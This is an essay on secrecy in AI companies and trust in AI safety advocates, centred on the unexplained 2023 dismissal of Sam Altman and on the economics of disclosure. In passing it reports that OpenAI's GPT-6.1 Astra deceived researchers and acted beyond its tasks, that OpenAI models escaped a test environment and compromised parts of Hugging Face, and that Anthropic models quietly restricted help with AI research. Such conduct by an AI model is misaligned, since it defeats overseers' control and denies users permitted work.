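# Secrecy in AI organisations and trust in AI safety advocates

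## What organisations keep secret, and why trust matters to AI safety advocates

AI companies make most of their important decisions in private, including which models to train, which to release, and who runs the company. Organisations that test models, fund safety research or campaign for laws also keep some of their dealings confidential. Outsiders usually learn what one of these organisations did, but less often why. In the best-known case, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 with almost no explanation. This secrecy is a practical problem for people who argue for limiting the risks of AI, because they need others to share power and information with them, and those people may refuse if they suspect they are not being told the truth.

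### A delay "for safety"

In July 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, and gave little explanation beyond safety. A week before the planned launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. It was the second postponement of the summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025).

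When a company says a model is too dangerous to release, there are at least three possible explanations. Its testers may have found a real danger, such as the model's ability to break into computer networks. The company may be in commercial trouble because the model is weaker than a rival's or costs too much to run, and citing safety sounds better than admitting the model isn't good enough yet. Or the company may want publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound worth paying for.

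Someone deciding whether to work with the company would act differently in each case. If the danger is real, a regulator should ask for the test results at once, a rival with a similar model should check its own, and both have some reason to think that this company slows down when its tests show danger. If the problem is commercial, a rival that slows down too loses its lead without making anything safer. If the company wants publicity, everyone should discount its next warning, even though that warning may be true.

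The announcement itself hardly helps an outsider choose. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the odds of danger against commercial trouble after the announcement:

P(danger | announcement) / P(trouble | announcement) = [P(announcement | danger) / P(announcement | trouble)] × [P(danger) / P(trouble)]

A company would be about equally willing to publish two reassuring words under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought danger twice as likely as trouble still thinks so. The same holds for the publicity explanation. Outsiders are therefore left with what they already believed about the company. To change their minds, it would have to do or reveal something that is easier under one explanation than under the others.

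Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, faced this problem in April 2026, when it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to a group of technology and security companies under the name Project Glasswing. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, predicted that sceptics would call the warnings a publicity stunt. It said there could be some truth in this, but cited tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute confirming that Mythos could carry out attacks in several stages. Other experts were unconvinced. The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026) reported that independent researchers soon showed that existing AI systems could find the same security holes, and the security researcher Gary McGraw argued that hoarding such a tool did not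 solve the real problem. It took outside testing to establish these two findings, which can both be correct because finding a hole and exploiting it in a long attack are different abilities.

In an October 2026 post described in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had had Mythos-class models since February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. A company that only wanted attention would be unlikely to give up that much, so the delay is evidence against the publicity explanation. The strength of that evidence depends on how large the lead was and whether the models were ready to sell in February, and outsiders mostly have Amodei's word on both points. Cynics also ask why Anthropic released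 Fable, Mythos's public sibling, at all if Mythos is so dangerous. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an analyst's essay in Stratechery, raised the same question. It found the company's actions understandable but argued that its justifications had fuelled the cynicism.

OpenAI gave outsiders more information in the same year. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it expanded testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September it shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its explanation, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", was nearly as vague as "for safety" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Press accounts gave more detail. The model had reportedly failed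 to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). An examiner could test for those failings, and they are a poor advertisement for a product meant to work unsupervised.

### What an organisation can withhold, and from whom

An organisation can hide a decision entirely. When Anthropic released its new models in June 2026, it limited their help with AI research without telling users. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", emphasising that users had not been told. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Anthropic quickly changed course. The models would still restrict this help, but they would now notify users whenever they refused such a request or passed it to a weaker model.

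More often, organisations announce a decision without publishing their reasons. Political scientists call publishing those reasons "transparency in rationale". Saying only that a decision was made "for safety" barely qualifies, because it gives a category of reason rather than the specific reason.

An organisation can also give its reasons for a decision but keep the discussion secret, including who objected, which options were rejected and how the vote went. Publishing these details is called open deliberation, or transparency in process. Governments also keep this kind of secret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both faced a voluntary federal review of their models, but the government had not published its details. Outsiders knew that a review took place but not how the reviewers reached their conclusions.

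Lastly, organisations may keep evidence secret, such as test results, data and technical details. Evidence transparency means publishing enough of it for outsiders to reach their own conclusions. The case for secrecy seems strongest here because some of this material is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if spread. For example, a full account of how a model broke into a network would also help future attackers. This concern hardly applies to disclosing that a company has delayed a model.

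Secrecy also depends on the audience. Anthropic's staff knew about the Mythos-class models in February. A small group of business partners could use them before June, and the British institute tested one, while the general public had to wait. These audiences can check different things and respond in different ways when they feel misled. Staff often see the evidence first-hand and can resign. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work in August. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, though Axios did not report their motives. Business partners can switch suppliers. Regulators can demand documents where the law allows it, and otherwise have to ask. Members of the public can seldom judge technical evidence even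 when they have it, and they cannot avoid sharing networks with the model.

### What trust is

The Bayesian argument depends heavily on what outsiders already think of a company, including whether they trust it. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party (to have something to lose) because one expects that party to do a particular thing that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control it.

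This makes trust narrower than cooperation. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate without trust when some outside control would punish deceit, when little is at stake, or when the other side's motives already lead it to do what they want. Two rival AI companies could both keep to a slowdown without trusting each other if an inspector could catch either one cheating. Trust is also narrower than predictability. Employees can predict how a boss who always punishes people for reporting bad news will react, but they don't trust that boss enough to report it.

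The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a person or organisation, from trustworthiness, a property of that person or organisation. It calls trust justified when good evidence supports it and well-grounded when the other party really is trustworthy. Outsiders may therefore have no good evidence for trusting a secretive company, even if it fully deserves their trust. Trust also usually covers a particular task, so one can trust a company to protect its models from theft without trusting it to report its own failures.

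In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) draw on earlier research to single out competence and integrity as two of the most important grounds for seeing a party as trustworthy. Competence is the technical ability to do the job, and integrity is keeping to a set of principles that the observer finds acceptable. For the delayed model, competence is whether the company's testers can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and integrity is whether the company would admit to a dangerous one when the admission costs it money. Because integrity depends on which principles the observer accepts, a person who thinks nobody should build these systems may mark a company down on integrity even if it keeps every promise it makes.

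Philosophers disagree about whether trust depends on motive. On one view, it is enough that the other party will probably do what one relies on it to do, for whatever reason. Russell Hardin adds that the party must want to keep the relationship going and so count one's interests among its own. Critics answer that this describes mere reliability. Annette Baier, who grounded trust in goodwill, argued that people we trust can betray us, while those we merely rely on can only disappoint us. The dispute matters in practice to anyone dealing with an AI company. A company that is careful because careful products sell will stay careful for as long as they sell. That may be enough for a regulator concerned with the short term. A regulator that expects the market to change will want to see what the company does when caution loses money, and Amodei's October post, which listed nine decisions that he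 said had cost Anthropic commercially, reads like an attempt to show this.

Silence makes both grounds hard to judge, because people can decline to answer for very different reasons. Ferrin and colleagues study reticence, in which an accused party neither confirms nor denies an allegation. They note that a guilty party may stay silent in the expectation that proof will never surface. Others may be shielding a superior or subordinate who was responsible, keeping someone else's information confidential, or waiting for an official investigation to end.

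### O'Neill's argument for well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the common remedy for distrust, more openness, in the 2002 Reith Lectures, a yearly series of BBC radio talks. In the fourth lecture, "Trust and Transparency", she asked whether the new openness had created more opportunities for deception, according to the programme listing in the BBC's *The Reith Lectures 2002* (2002).

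*Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), a set of lecture excerpts, argues that people need trust only where they lack proof, so they will sometimes trust the wrong party. More trust is therefore not good in itself, since the victims of a pyramid scheme trusted the people who defrauded them. The aim should be to place trust well, which includes refusing it to those who do not deserve it.

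O'Neill then distinguishes secrecy from deception and blames deception for damaging trust. Families and doctors, for example, keep confidences within relationships of high trust. Publishing more material does not reliably stop people from deliberately misleading others. It can give the public more information than they can sort, and it can make speakers less honest, because those who know that their every word will become public "may massage the truth". Being able to trace a particular claim to its source and run some checks on it does help. For specialised work, O'Neill wants institutions to account for themselves to people with the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it.

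A company that says it is delaying a model "for safety", when the real reason is that the model isn't good enough yet, has deceived people. Saying "we are delaying the model and will not say why" would have been more secretive but more honest. If the safety reason is true, the remaining fault is that nobody outside the company can check it.

O'Neill observes that public distrust grew in the same years that transparency increased, and takes this as a sign that openness may damage trust. This is the weakest part of the argument, because O'Neill also argues in the same lectures that polls record only what people say, and that there is no very good evidence of a real decline in trust. Such doubtful figures can't show that openness is harmful, and even a real decline would not show what caused it. The point about checking does not depend on these figures.

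O'Neill prefers to judge trust by how people behave. People who truly distrust tap water, for example, buy bottled water. She concedes that behaviour proves little either way when nobody can opt out, and the public can't opt out of much of AI's effect on them. In August 2026, Amodei described the public's negative view of AI as "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (reproduced in Willison, 2026), which is the kind of claim that O'Neill thought hardest to establish.

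### Who the safety advocates are and what they need

A safety advocate is a person or organisation that argues for limiting the risks of AI. Some sit on company boards, as Helen Toner did at OpenAI, and others work inside the companies on testing and safeguards. Third-party evaluators examine models or conduct and report what they find. One of them, METR, evaluated an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Funders pay for much of the research. Campaigners press for laws and criticise companies in public, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI did in the exchange that prompted Amodei's October post. These roles overlap. Amodei argues for regulation and also sells AI, and *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) points out that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic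 staff.

Advocates have little power of their own, so they need others to trust them enough to share power, information or commitments without expecting to be misled or exploited. Sharing any of these carries a risk. When executives and investors accept an advocate as a director, they give that person a vote on what happens to them. A company that opens an unreleased model to an evaluator risks a leak and a damaging report. Legislators who pass an AI safety law such as California's SB 53, which Amodei says Anthropic helped bring about, rely on technical claims that few of them can check.

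Agreements between rivals require the most trust. By August 2026 the leading companies had signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier, and in September four of them endorsed a possible pause, which immediately met with distrust. Toner has described pacing as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or under compulsion. Inspections and penalties can substitute for trust when a slowdown is compulsory, much as Mayer and colleagues describe. In a voluntary slowdown, a company that keeps its word loses ground to one that only pretends to. Freedman warned that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its makers intended.

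People who want these arrangements to work disagree about how much openness is needed. Some think an organisation that asks for cooperation must publish its reasons for major decisions. Others think disclosure can spread dangerous knowledge or make people less candid, so silence is sometimes the responsible choice. Still others want independent examiners to review what the public cannot see and report publicly on whether the organisation's account is true.

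## The OpenAI board's unexplained dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, explained the decision in a few lines, and lost control of the company within five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company, and its board was responsible for the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do any intellectual work a person can) benefits all of humanity. Investors had no vote, and MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, pointed out that even Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no power at board level. But the directors depended on staff who could leave and investors who could stop funding the company, and both groups wanted to know why the board had dismissed Altman.

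The board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three members from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Toner and McCauley had also worked in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that effective altruists had been early funders of research into AI's long-term effects. It added that the movement's reputation had collapsed a year earlier along with the fortunes of Sam Bankman-Fried, a famous adherent who defrauded customers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

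### Five days in November

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They announced the decision on Friday. In their statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and said they no longer had confidence in him. Brockman, who chaired the board, had not known about the plan and quit. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* observed that companies usually part from an executive with faint praise or a euphemism. OpenAI's directors had come close to calling Altman a liar, so anyone reading the statement would want to know what he was supposed to have lied about.

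Employees were the first to ask about the dismissal. At a hastily called staff meeting, at least two asked Sutskever whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues of The Information. In Platformer's account, Sutskever suggested that the board had needed to remove Altman to make sure that OpenAI built AGI for everyone's benefit. Some employees took this to mean that Altman had been pushing a dangerous technology too fast.

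On Saturday, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told staff the opposite, writing in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" but did not give details. Platformer argued that together, the official statements all but exonerated Altman, because it made no sense to remove the head of a company worth up to $90 billion over an unspecified miscommunication.

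The executive team also confronted the directors in person, at a meeting Sutskever described under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). The executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. That answer is defensible, since a nonprofit set up to make AI safe might do more good by closing than by building something dangerous. But the executives had come to find out what Altman had done, and they left without learning it.

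Murati also pressed the directors. She later testified that she had wanted a fuller justification and had thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Investors had found out when everyone else did. Fortune (2023) relayed a Forbes report that some of them planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power.

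On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. In a second statement, the directors wrote that Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They were repeating Friday's charge in stronger words, and again gave no example. Shear then posted that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety and that its reasoning was "completely different", but he did not explain that reasoning.

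By the early hours of Monday, the board had been willing to explain its reasons to Murati in private, though not to the staff. Field describes text messages from that time, made public at the trial, in which Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you".

Early on Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. By mid-afternoon more than 95 per cent of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the two men returned, and the number of signatures later passed 750. The letter mainly criticised how the board had acted, saying that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had jeopardised the employees' work. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

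On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman and Brockman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. The old board had still not published any example of Altman misleading it.

### Why the directors said so little

The best-documented reason for the board's silence is that the directors were protecting Murati as a source. In *The Optimist*, a 2025 book on Altman, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes that the directors felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati (quoted in manton, 2025). They had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a new chief executive, but she led the revolt instead.

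Sutskever's testimony supports the first half of this. He had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he testified that "most or all" of its screenshots came from Murati. Toner told the court that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. Murati could have solved the directors' problem by speaking up. According to Toner, she instead refused to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, which the directors could hardly do without the evidence she had given them.

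Fear of retaliation probably contributed to the board's silence, although the evidence for it comes from before the dismissal. Sutskever's memo had a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and kept it from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". It is fair to infer that the same fear kept the directors quiet afterwards. Altman began negotiating his return the first weekend after the dismissal, so anyone the directors named might soon be working for him again, as Murati was by the end of the week.

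Another common explanation, that lawyers told the directors to say little, is mostly conjecture. Such advice would have been ordinary, since publicly calling someone a liar invites a defamation suit, and Altman wondered in a text to Murati whether the board was preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. The legal pressure Toner has described was to abandon the decision rather than to hide the reasons for it. In December 2023 she said a company lawyer had warned her that she would breach her fiduciary duties, the obligations a director owes the organisation, unless she resigned at once. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that Toner called this an "intimidation tactic".

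The directors may also have doubted that their evidence would hold up if they published it, though none has said so. Much of Sutskever's memo was second-hand. In it, he claimed that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't check a claim about Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe with Brockman, or speak to several people whom the memo named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He testified that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, but also that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". If the directors had published the memo that weekend, the people in it could have started contradicting it within hours.

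Even with sound evidence, the complaint was hard to explain in a press release. The directors objected to many small episodes, and Toner later said that Altman could always come up with an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each one. A single example would have looked too trivial to justify dismissing a chief executive, and a full list would have identified the people who supplied the examples.

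### What came out later

The first proper explanation came within a week, when an unnamed person familiar with the board's thinking told Axios that no single incident had led to the dismissal and that most of the directors had come to doubt that Altman was being fully candid with them. Toner said much the same on the record that December. She said the issue was trust and not AI safety, but would not go into details.

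*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports a May 2024 interview in which Toner gave the details. She accused Altman of withholding information for years and in some cases of "outright lying to the board". She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. By her account, matters came to a head after she co-published a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. Hetzner noted that readers could dismiss this as sour grapes from the losing side. The six-month delay in explaining the decision made it easier to dismiss.

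Hagey's 2025 account drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Hagey's account made the details of Murati's role public and supported Toner's claim that Altman had lied about her to Sutskever.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman and obtained the memos. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted their description of the memos' contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said there were many small episodes that added up, rather than the one terrible thing Sutskever had long been rumoured to have seen. Farrow saw Altman more as a people-pleaser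 who tells each group what it wants to hear than as a Machiavellian. The two reporters also spent months investigating lurid rumours about Altman's private life, found no evidence for them, and concluded that rivals were spreading them. Farrow thought these false stories had made the serious criticism harder to see.

Witnesses testified about the dismissal under oath the next month, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, who co-founded the organisation, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner testified by video that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived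 her, but that she had still wanted him to remain chief executive. Altman disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

The trial did not settle who was right. The jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their finding and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors never reached the underlying allegations. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, so even a verdict on them might have done little to settle whether Altman had misled the directors.

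The directors' account hardly changed between the anonymous briefing of November 2023 and the testimony of May 2026. People who invent a reason under pressure tend to revise it later, so this consistency is decent evidence that the directors dismissed Altman because they had stopped believing him. It is weaker evidence that they were right to distrust him, since much of what they knew came from Murati and Sutskever.

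### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI declined a second chance to explain the dismissal after a law firm investigated it. Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded an independent investigation as a condition of leaving. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had full confidence in Altman, and that he would become a director again. It published a summary of the findings a few paragraphs long.

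The summary attributes the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. It rules out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners as causes. It criticises the old directors for acting quickly and without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It finds that they had the authority to dismiss him, although his conduct "did not mandate removal".

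The summary does not establish whether Altman misled the board. WilmerHale concluded that the board's original statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". That means the directors did think Altman had not been candid, but it leaves open whether they were right. The phrase about removal is also ambiguous. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took it to mean that the board should not have dismissed Altman. It could equally mean that his conduct was bad enough to permit dismissal but not to require it. Gerut also noted that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

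OpenAI has not published a fuller report, and one may not exist. In its announcement, the company said that the lawyers had briefed the committee several times but did not mention a written report. Farrow brought up the review while discussing things that people inside OpenAI felt had been covered up or "deliberately not documented", and contrasted it with the hundreds of published pages from the law firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies brought down by accounting fraud.

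The old directors could argue that they had a source to protect and only a weekend to decide what to say. The new board had more than three months, professional investigators and access to everyone involved. It had some reason to be cautious, because witnesses speak more freely in confidence and opponents in a lawsuit can demand written findings. But it could still have said, without naming anyone, whether the investigators had found that Altman misled the board. OpenAI was asking people to trust its chief executive because of an inquiry into his honesty, without telling them what the inquiry had found on that question.

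### How effective altruism got the blame

Because the board gave no examples, outsiders came up with their own explanations. Sutskever's remark to staff about AGI suggested that safety was a motive, and on the first day The Information linked the dismissal to arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. By Monday, MacLellan was calling it a "leading theory" that the directors feared Altman was commercialising the technology before the right safeguards were in place. Others speculated about a secret technical breakthrough.

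The theory that the board dismissed Altman over safety soon became a theory about effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the world's path to the benefits of AI. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* also used religious language in its headline, as did "How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—And Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI", a news story listed in gwern's bibliography of the affair. Platformer, which had some sympathy for the board's worries, concluded that the affair had made AI safety advocates look like "laughingstocks".

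Lightcap and Shear had by then both denied that safety was the cause. Toner denied it too when she stepped down, writing that the board was "not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". These denials had little effect, probably because nobody who made them offered a convincing alternative, and "a breakdown in communication" did not explain the facts as well as a dispute over safety did.

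Some facts also supported the theory. Two of the four directors had ties to effective altruism, and Toner had published the paper that favoured Anthropic. Her remark about the destruction of the company sounded as if she would rather have no OpenAI than an unsafe one. Another fact came out only two years later, when Sutskever testified in a deposition that the directors had discussed a merger on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive and that he was "very unhappy about it". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. At the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism, and about the marriage between its co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

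However, the theory does not explain well why the board acted. The merger talks came after the dismissal, so they cannot show what motivated it. Sutskever wrote the case against Altman, whose removal he had considered for at least a year. He was not an ally of Toner's. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for her to publish her paper while she was a director, and had at one point supported removing her from the board. Murati, who supplied most of his evidence, described her own concerns as "completely management related".

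Still, the flat denials that safety was involved were misleading. The person who briefed Axios said that the directors saw their main job as making sure that OpenAI developed powerful AI safely, and felt they could not do it if they could not trust what Altman told them. Some of the alleged lies were about safety procedures. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through the company's Deployment Safety Board. The directors thought that a chief executive who misled people about safety checks made their job impossible, though they had not acted on any disagreement about how fast OpenAI should move. Many people with no interest in effective altruism would have understood that concern, but the board never stated it publicly at the time.

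Safety advocates and their critics drew different lessons. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi called the story blaming effective altruists a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies. thezvi shares many of the safety advocates' concerns, so the judgement about who spread the story is partisan, but later testimony supports calling it false about the main motive. Farrow thought Altman had used his return to argue more broadly that this kind of safety-mindedness no longer had a place in a race with such large economic stakes. Toner and McCauley concluded in the Economist that no AI company could be relied on to govern itself under the pressure of profit.

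### Would giving reasons have saved the board?

Many people who have read the later accounts think the board should have explained its decision. *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?*, an essay posted by asator, invites readers to imagine that the board had announced the facts in Hagey's book: that top executives had complained about Altman for months, with screenshots to support them, and that he had lied to one director in order to push out another. Farrow told WNYC that Altman won investors over by saying the board had fired him for something vaporous, and that the directors' lack of transparency helped make this possible. A specific charge would have been harder to dismiss. In their letter, staff attacked the board's process but did not dispute its reasons, which most of the signatories had never seen.

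But employees also had a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI had been planning to let them sell some of their shares at a valuation close to the $90 billion that Platformer mentioned, and few investors would have paid that price for a company that had lost its chief executive and was losing its staff. The risk of losing equity also seems to have affected what former employees said in public. They had kept quiet under exit agreements that threatened their vested equity, as Hetzner recounts, and few spoke out until the press exposed the terms in 2024. Altman replied that the company had never taken anyone's equity back and that the clause should not have existed. Money did not necessarily motivate everyone, since Sutskever, who held shares, testified that he was not concerned about losing them the weekend after Altman's dismissal.

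Microsoft's job offers made it less risky for OpenAI's staff to rebel. An employee who threatens to resign normally risks unemployment, but from Monday they could expect to do similar work for the same boss at a richer company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Some signatories may therefore have agreed with much of the board's case.

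The two people who knew the board's reasons best still turned against it, which is the best evidence that explaining those reasons would not have been enough. Sutskever had written the case against Altman but signed the letter, he testified, to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati had supplied the evidence and had heard the directors go through all their reasons by Sunday night. She then texted Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". Both changed sides because they thought OpenAI was about to collapse. Platformer similarly concluded at the time that the board would have lost to Altman even if it had communicated well.

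But that evidence concerns Sunday and Monday, when the collapse was already under way. An explanation on Friday would have reached employees before Microsoft made its offers and most employees had taken a side. The directors did not realise how little time they had. According to Axios' source, they expected a campaign from outside but not near-unanimous opposition from staff. Sutskever had thought that employees would not "feel strongly either way".

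Altman's defenders would have quickly rebutted a written explanation from four directors, two of them little known to the staff, even if it had come on Friday. They could have said, as some later did, that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a minor research preview hardly worth reporting to the board. The directors needed someone employees trusted, most obviously Murati, to confirm the charges. In testimony that Field quotes, Toner said that Murati had been watching for a change in the wind without seeing that "she was the wind". The board might have survived with Murati's public support and a few verified examples. If it had offered only the examples, it would probably still have lost, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer signatures against it.

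Even if the board had still lost, explaining the dismissal would have been better for other safety advocates. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor who spoke to MacLellan that Monday, thought the board might have made the right decision but undermined its own goals by carrying it out badly. Outsiders could not judge whether the decision was right, and many decided that four directors had nearly destroyed a company over a belief about the end of the world. If the board had published even one verified case of Altman misleading people about a safety check, Khosla could still have called its members zealots, but employees and investors would have had a reason to doubt him.

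## The view that organisations must give their reasons

People who think organisations must publish their reasons for major decisions need not also ask for minutes or test data. Their most precise argument comes from two 1981 economics papers on what buyers should think of a seller who withholds information.

### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose box contains between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can stay silent, but cannot lie about it because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer will conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying so. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them,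 and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

Economists call the process behind this result unravelling. Suppose many companies have each delayed a model, and outsiders who knew their reasons would give them scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company wants the highest score it can get. If none of them explains the delay, outsiders give every company the average, 50. Any company above 50 then gains by explaining. Once those companies have done so, the silent ones lie between 0 and 50, so outsiders give them 25. Companies between 25 and 50 then explain too, and the score for silence falls to 12.5. This continues until the only company with nothing to gain from explaining is one that scores 0.

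Smith gives a general proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the process cannot stop earlier. It could stop only at a company that does equally well by speaking and by staying silent. If that company's score is T, staying silent must also give it a score of T. But the silent companies score between 0 and T, so their average is T/2, which equals T only when T is 0.

Vague statements help an organisation no more than silence does. In Grossman's example, a seller who says "at least six apples" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same logic, a company that delays a model "for safety" without saying more should expect outsiders to assume the weakest safety concern that would make the phrase true. But *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found that people in laboratory games were not sceptical enough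 of silence.

The argument depends on outsiders being able to check what a company tells them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A reason for a decision therefore counts as disclosure only if it is specific. Where buyers cannot check quality, Grossman suggests a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. An AI company could similarly promise to publish its test results by a fixed date and accept a penalty if it did not.

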